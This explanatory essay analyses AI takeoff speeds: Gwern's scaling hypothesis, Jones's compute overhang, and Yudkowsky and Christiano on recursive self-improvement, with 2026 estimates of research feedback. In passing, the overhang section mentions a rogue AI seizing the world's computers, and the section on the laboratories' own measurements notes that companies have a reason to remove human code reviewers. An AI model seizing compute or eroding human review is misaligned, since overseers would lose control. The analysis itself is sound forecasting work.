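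Hanson conceded that architecture seemed to have a substantial influence on performance, but he did not think it was obviously larger than in most earlier AI. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview from before GPT-3, examples of "big, lumpy innovations" that greatly improved a system could shift his view of intelligence. GPT-3 came from spending much more on an existing method, so by that standard it gave him little reason to change his view. The transformer is a better candidate for such an innovation, but the post does not discuss it.

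Hanson returned to the subject in March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023) discusses large language models by name.

### The argument of "The Scaling Hypothesis"

Gwern's essay explains why scale alone might be enough, starting from what it calls the strong scaling hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have a design that they can enlarge and apply to almost any data, sophisticated behaviour will appear as they train ever larger networks on harder and more varied problems, because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all of them. In this view a powerful network is a weak one made bigger, much as the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

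The essay applies this to predicting text one character at a time. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings that down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to between 3 and 4. Learning which words tend to occur together takes it below 3 bits, and at about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2 bits, the text sounds human for a few sentences before contradicting itself, perhaps by treating a living person as dead.

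People score about 0.7 bits per character on the same task. Gwern put the remaining gap at more than 0.4 bits and argued that it contains most of what we call understanding, such as cause and effect, other people's motives and the logic of an argument, though these contribute very little to the average. One of his examples is a 73-character sentence about a woman named Janelle, in which the model must choose between "he" and "she". A model that guesses loses 1 bit more than one that understands, which averages to 0.014 bits per character over the sentence.

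The essay also explains why a large model might learn rules instead of memorising examples. Early in training, storing examples is easier than learning a method. But the training text contains so many sums that a table of them all would be far bigger than the rule for addition, and eventually the rule predicts better for its size. Later results on grokking in small networks fit this account.

Gwern had long found the argument logically sound but unconvincing. Learning the subtle patterns might have required more text than exists, impossibly large models, or a different design. GPT-3 changed his mind because it was much larger than he had expected and the scaling curve still had not bent.

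Gwern's essay overstates how much GPT-3 lowered the loss from GPT-2. Gwern says that the loss halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, which is also what Kaplan's parameter formula gives for a model of its size, so GPT-3 reduced it by only a quarter. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measured the two models on different texts. Gwern projects a loss of 1.24 nats for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, a fall of 28%, and asks what that would bring. The correction helps Gwern's case, because this fall would be about as large, proportionally, as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

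### Whether belief in scale was the scarce insight

Google invented the transformer and had more money and hardware than OpenAI, but OpenAI built GPT-3. Gwern argued that this was because the other laboratories did not believe scaling would work. He thought Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, was too practical to spend millions on a speculative model. He thought DeepMind held a "weak scaling hypothesis" and expected to rebuild the brain's abilities module by module. On this view, researchers could scale each module but would still have to invent it first.

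OpenAI, the smaller company, was betting on what it regarded as a secret, that simple methods plus scale would be enough. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, as saying that the field already had the ideas and that, besides data and compute, the missing piece was conviction. Gwern also notes that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, no comparable model had passed even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing NLG.

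The claim that one group holds a decisive insight therefore survives in a weaker form. OpenAI did act on an idea that its rivals rejected. But it had published the evidence, so the idea stayed exclusive only while others doubted it, and they would stop doubting it once it succeeded. The essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote after the Second World War that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible, since scientists work differently on a problem they know has an answer. By the end of 2021 DeepMind had trained Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model three times GPT-3's size. OpenAI had led in size for about a year and a half and gained nothing decisive in that time.

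The episode is still awkward for gradualists. Their argument depends on competing developers investing heavily as soon as a weaker system shows promise. GPT-2 had shown promise in 2019 and Kaplan's curves were public from January 2020, but the richest laboratories held back. If the next unpopular idea gives a much larger advantage than GPT-3 did, a delay of a year and a half could matter a great deal. The money the doubters had left unspent is a separate part of the problem.

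The module-by-module plan that Gwern attributed to DeepMind could end in a sharper jump than scaling a single design, even though it sounds more like Hanson's gradual accumulation. Gwern wrote that little would surprise anyone under the modular plan until the final assembly. A laboratory that scales a single design, by contrast, produces a working general system at every size.

### Transformers and Chinchilla as insights

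Ideas still mattered to progress by scale, because somebody had to find a design worth scaling. Gwern thought transformers were mostly a gain in efficiency, and that older recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, would probably have worked too, though they would have cost more and been harder to engineer. Kaplan found that one such network fell behind transformers on later tokens, which suggests a real gap but doesn't show how much extra compute would close it.

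One way to judge an idea is by how much compute it saves. A method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the operations shifts the whole curve of loss against compute left by a factor of ten. Frequent small shifts blend into a steady trend, as Hanson expected. If one team had a method that shifted the curve a thousandfold or more, that would look much more like Yudkowsky's decisive insight.

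The value of Chinchilla's correction can be estimated from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. With their constants, the part of the loss that better training could remove is

$$\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

In Chinchilla's fitted formula, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens give a loss 0.312 nats above the irreducible minimum. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, reaches the same loss with about 39% of the compute. Correcting the ratio would have cut compute by a factor of about 2.5 at GPT-3's scale, though other estimates of the formula's uncertain constants would change this number. The idea was useful, but OpenAI had already multiplied compute by more than 13 in going from its second-largest GPT-3 model to its largest.

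A commenter on the review of the debate thought such gains might favour Yudkowsky, reasoning that if a model with 13 billion parameters can match one from the previous generation that was ten times larger, on a tenth of the training compute, that is a big win for algorithms. Another commenter thought that language models had needed a large minimum of compute before anything worked, and that most of the innovation since then had been algorithmic. Both points count against the idea that compute did everything, but they don't show that one group had an algorithm to itself. Google published the transformer, which OpenAI then used, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla recipe.

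AlphaGo is a better example of an insight that money could not replace, because the older tree-search programs had stalled. Its essential ideas were also public within months.

### Whether the curve describes intelligence or text

The gradualist reading of the scaling laws has another weakness. Different network designs trained on text follow similar curves, which suggests that the shape of the curve comes largely from the text. On Gwern's account of learning, human writing contains patterns of every degree of rarity, from spelling to the steps of a proof. A model that learns the common patterns first will improve smoothly, with smaller gains each time, because the remaining patterns get gradually rarer. If so, an AI that learns from something other than human writing might improve quite differently.

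The other scaling experiments resolve only part of this. Henighan and colleagues also found power laws outside text, so smooth improvement is not limited to language. But the exponents differed, so the rate of improvement depends on the data. In every case, the model was also predicting a fixed dataset prepared in advance.

AlphaGo Zero generated its training data by playing against itself. Every improvement gave it a stronger opponent and so better games to learn from, and it passed the best human players within days. In 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that Go had gone in two years from no program seriously challenging a professional to programs far beyond any human. He took this as a sign that rapid gains did not even require an AI that improves its own design.

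Yudkowsky also anticipated a possible reply from Hanson's side, that Go is a closed world a computer can simulate perfectly, while the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks. He answered that people pick up such facts from one another, so an AI might pick them up quickly too. He wanted anyone who assumed otherwise to say so openly and watch for evidence against it.

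The reply is strongest where learning depends on slow experiments. An AI that designs drugs must still wait for cells to grow. The reply is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer at once and a system can generate unlimited practice for itself. Zhang and colleagues also found that an earlier curve no longer fitted newer models on competition mathematics. A gradualist who relies on the loss curve for text has least reason to trust it in mathematics and programming, the skills that AI research uses most.

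## Where a jump could still come from: unspent money and AI that improves AI

The scaling laws don't predict how fast developers will add compute or whether people or AI will do the research, so takeoff could still be sudden. Companies might abruptly spend far more than before, or AI might become good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. On either view, GPT-3 changed the expected source of a jump but did not rule one out.

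### Jones's case for an overhang

An overhang is a stock of resources that would yield a large jump in AI ability as soon as somebody used it. In July 2020 Andy Jones described a scenario that worried him, in which the world has been able to build transformative AI for some time before anyone notices, and the AI that is then built is far more capable than anyone expected.

Jones was answering orthonormal, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, who had remarked in a post about the developmental stages of GPT models that GPT-3 at least made a hardware overhang less likely. The reasoning is presumably that companies which learn early that scale works will keep spending as hardware improves, leaving less unused computing power when somebody finds the last missing idea. Jones thought the unused resources were there already. He expected that within months GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times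 larger at companies such as Google and Facebook.

He compared the cost of GPT-3 with the budgets of large technology companies. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, which he rounded to $100 billion in total. He therefore found it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1 billion or more on a model a hundred times larger. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

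Cheaper hardware could leave room for a larger jump. The $5 million estimate assumed about $1,000 per petaflop-day, based on data-centre chips at $10,000 each. Consumer graphics cards implied a floor of about $25 per petaflop-day. A hundred times GPT-3's compute would cost $364 million at the higher price and $9 million at the floor, and a thousand times would cost $3.6 billion and $91 million. Jones doubted that anyone could get close to the floor, because if they could, somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

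He also listed what might stand in the way.

| Constraint | His reasoning in 2020 | Did he expect it to stop a scale-up? |
|---|---|---|
| The scaling law might break | Kaplan's estimate of where the formulas conflict was less than three times GPT-3's compute | Unsure; longer passages of text might push the limit back |
| Length of text a model can read at once | GPT-3 read 2,048 tokens, and in a simple design doubling the length quadruples the cost | Novel-length text looked unlikely |
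| Training text | A thousandfold scale-up would need about 10 trillion tokens, fewer than the world's books contain | No |
| Networking | Connecting 500,000 chips is far harder than connecting 500 | Possibly, for longer than a few months |
| Chip supply | GPT-3 used about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several hundredfold projects could exhaust the supply | For some months |
| Profit | Competing companies with similar models would drive prices down | No |
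| Running costs | GPT-3 wrote about 500 pages per dollar, and a model a thousand times larger would cost $2 a page | No |

Jones underestimated how hard it would be to get enough training text. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 32 trillion tokens, three times his figure, and most books are not available to download.

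Jones also considered what would follow a thousandfold scale-up. If the model was plainly better than people at a wide range of paid work, investors or governments might fund another thousandfold increase. If it could design better algorithms and hardware, he expected Christiano's gradual takeoff, with its four-year doubling of world output. If it could do neither, progress would slow to the pace of chip improvement. Jones's overhang was a sudden rise in spending, and he did not claim that foom would follow.

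### How the money was actually spent

No model trained with a hundred times GPT-3's compute appeared within months. Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that several models, notably one from Google, had more parameters than GPT-3, but that nobody had announced one trained with close to a hundred times as much compute.

Jones agreed. He called his post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold one very unlikely. He said he had wrongly assumed that his own reaction to GPT-3 was typical, when he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading them was much harder than he had thought, and he was "not unhappy about this".

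PaLM, in April 2022, used about eight times GPT-3's training compute. GPT-4, in March 2023, used about 60 times GPT-3's, by the outside estimate that Finnveden adopted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute would have reached 50 to 95 times GPT-3's by March 2023, so GPT-4 was roughly on the long-term trend.

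Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce. If the earlier growth rate had continued to October 2026, the largest models would have used between 7,000 and 28,000 times GPT-3's compute, but developers have not published the figures that would confirm this extrapolation. Developers also use compute for post-training, and the scaling laws for that stage are largely unpublished.

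Jones was therefore right that the money existed but wrong about how quickly companies would spend it. The outcome looks gradual partly because the large laboratories doubted scaling, which is not the reason gradualists give.

### The overhangs that remained

In 2021 Gwern argued that GPT-3 had used up a small overhang, the amount an industrial computer-science laboratory could spend on a single project. Going much further would take a much larger budget, though still a small one by the standards of other industries. He put it at 10% of the cost of a failed erectile dysfunction drug. He listed other overhangs that would matter later: the falling cost of hardware, methods that compress a trained model into a smaller one, and the world's computers, if a rogue AI could get hold of them. Many of these keep growing even if no laboratory raises its budget.

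Another jump could come from the difference between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it, which Gwern described in the discussion of Jones's post. Predicting a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so the compute that trained GPT-3 could have produced about 900 billion tokens of new text. That is nearly 400,000 years of full-time work for somebody who writes 15 words a minute. Real systems generate text less efficiently than this, but a developer who has just trained a model still owns enough machines to run a great many copies of it. Copies of GPT-3 would have produced a lot of mediocre text, but copies of a model that could do AI research would give the developer a large research staff all at once.

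Laboratories also have an unintended reserve of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and that experiments took the rest. A company in that position could make one run up to ten times larger without buying more chips by pausing its experiments.

Christiano's main answer to the overhang argument was that the money would already have been spent. In the September 2021 chat, he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and expected this to reach trillions before the most powerful systems arrived. A company competing with an industry of that size would find few easy improvements that everybody else had missed.

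He also said that a jump from $100 billion of research spending in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Yearly spending would have to grow at least tenfold. The available evidence suggests slower growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and spending should grow more slowly than that because each unit of computing gets cheaper.

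Christiano also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. This applies to proposals for a pause. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause in AI development. If a pause stopped AI from working on AI while chip factories kept running, it would build up an overhang of its own, and ending the pause suddenly could cause a jump.

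### A pile just below and just above criticality

The argument that self-improvement could cause a jump doesn't depend on unspent money. Christiano had responded to it in *Takeoff Speeds*, arguing that a system only moderately good at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it. Yudkowsky replied that simple models of self-improvement don't behave that way, and compared them to a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor.

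In a nuclear pile, each splitting atom releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about a twenty-thousandth of its starting size, while one with a factor of 1.001, only 0.2% higher, grows about 22,000-fold.

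Yudkowsky granted that an almost critical nuclear pile existed before the first critical one, but only an hour before. He thought AI that was mediocre at self-improvement might likewise come only a month, or an hour, before AI that was great at it. He also compared this to human evolution, saying that in the last 10,000 years, a moment in evolutionary time, people went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI.

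Christiano replied that if some system could foom in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would do so first. He pictured AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. Yudkowsky asked whether a slow step, such as journal editors approving papers, would then prevent the foom for ever. Christiano said he meant the field's actual output, with every real bottleneck included.

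They could not agree on how to measure that output. Christiano suggested tracking how fast the compute needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. Economists now use the same quantity to study the question.

### One formula that allows both outcomes

Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same ability. Keep the number of researchers and chips fixed, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

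$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,A^{E}$$

The constant $g$ sets the initial pace. Better AI helps with research, but the remaining ideas get harder to find, and the exponent $E$ combines these two effects. Cunningham and colleagues use the same threshold of 1. When $E$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises, and when $E$ equals 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, progress speeds up by itself, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

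Under this formula, each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-E}$ times as long as the one before. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of 12 months.

| $E$ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 4 years | 23 years | No limit |
| 0.9 | 12.9 months | 16 months | 22 months | No limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | No limit |
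| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 9 months | 6 months | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 23 days | 17 hours | 2 years |

Christiano's sequence of six months and then three corresponds to an exponent of 2. With that exponent, the formula has efficiency becoming infinite after two years. In reality something would run out first, so the last column only gives the time by which the formula must fail.

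The inputs are smooth in every row, but the outcomes range from stagnation to an explosion. Yudkowsky is right that a threshold separates these outcomes, though Christiano is also right that crossing it need not look dramatic, since the rows for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by less than two months at the second doubling. If $E$ climbs slowly from below 1, the first self-sustaining system will improve slowly. A sudden takeoff requires $E$ to rise well above 1 within a few months, perhaps because somebody finds the missing insight that Yudkowsky expects.

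The comparison with a pile also conceals the importance of time. A neutron generation in a pile lasts a small fraction of a second, but a new AI model takes months to develop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a model. His reproduction number $R$ is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, and small improvements amplify themselves when $R$ is above 1. If an improvement needs a time $\tau$ to reach the next system, its effect cannot grow faster than

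$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

however many researchers and chips a laboratory adds. With a half-year cycle and Yudkowsky's figure of 1.001, the effect of an improvement would take at least 347 years to double. At 1.1 it would take at least 3.6 years, and at 2 at least six months. With a cycle of one day, though, a value of 1.1 could double it in about a week. Yudkowsky's foom has an AI that rewrites its own code, which is one way the cycle could become that short. Training a new model from scratch takes much longer.

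Even in a real pile, power rises more slowly than his example suggests. In uranium, roughly 0.65% of the neutrons emerge seconds late, and a pile with a multiplication factor of 1.001 needs them to keep growing. Its power therefore rises over minutes, and operators have time to respond.

Burtsev also simulated how long AI would take to go from human-level ability to superintelligence, changing only the strength of the feedback. Without feedback it took 72 years. As he raised the strength, the interval fell to 53 years, then 12, then 2.7, and then less than half a year. In the 12-year case, the system is above the threshold only briefly and slightly, and falls back below it well before human-level AI. No one has measured the real strength, so he chose values that show different kinds of behaviour, and the simulation is not a forecast. It does show how strongly the interval depends on the feedback.

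Laboratories can also cross the threshold together, even if none of them crosses it alone. If each one's improvements quickly reach the others through published papers, shared software or people changing jobs, the whole field can accelerate. The takeoff would then be sudden, but closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's, because no single project would pull far ahead of the rest.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

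Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify the loop in which more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The loop sustains itself if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

They assumed that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, because both had been roughly tripling every year. For ability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assumed that gains in efficiency count the same as extra compute. One more point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes researchers at least 15% more productive.

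Their rough estimate of the actual gain was 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped programmers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

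Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appeared to be strengthening. They call the calculation very rough, and changing one input can reverse it:

- **Reported productivity.** They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4% per point.
- **Timing.** The 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it would be 17% per point, above the threshold.
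- **Efficiency.** Another estimate has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it.

This weakly suggests that AI research had not crossed the threshold by mid-2026, but it is no evidence that the threshold was far away.

### The laboratories' own measurements

The laboratories have published larger numbers, but most of them measure something other than the speed of research.

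| Figure | Who reported it | Why research may have sped up less |
|---|---|---|
| Staff feel about four times as productive | Anthropic | People judge their own speed badly, and one influential 2025 study found that AI slowed programmers down |
| Engineers merge about eight times as much code as in 2024 | Anthropic | More code does not mean proportionally more discoveries |
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Anthropic, as Fortune reported | People still choose and check much of the work |
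| Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, against 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic | Decisions are only one part of research |
| The share of research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI | This counts what OpenAI spent, and the share must have started at 1% or less |

The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code takes half of a team's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the job would go only twice as fast. Companies therefore have a reason to remove the human reviewers, since doing so would remove that limit.

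Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet." The condition in the formula is different. Progress can accelerate by itself while people still do part of the research, if AI adds enough to their output. Full automation, however, might not bring acceleration if good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI improves. I. J. Good overlooked this possibility in his 1965 argument, from which Yudkowsky started.

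### Bottlenecks and a narrow explosion

Even above the threshold, an acceleration might not last. If two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI helps most where a computer can easily check results.

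A shortage of hardware might also end a spurt. One study they cite found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods work mainly at large scale, an AI that is improving itself on a fixed stock of chips will eventually run out of ways to improve. A foom would then need a hardware overhang or a great deal of money spent quickly. But the finding may only reflect what researchers chose to work on, since companies that keep buying chips have little reason to look for methods that suit small models.

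More capable models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train even more capable models. This feedback loop could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration even without better algorithms. It would probably work more slowly than the research loop, because companies have to build data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

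Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that help AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. The research loop depends only on the narrow abilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy changed little. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, with mathematics and software advancing faster than work that is harder to check.

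A narrow acceleration could fail Christiano's test, because world output might not double in four years before the narrow abilities became broad, and might then double in one. Until then the economic graph could stay flat, as Yudkowsky expected for other reasons, even while AI improved faster every month.
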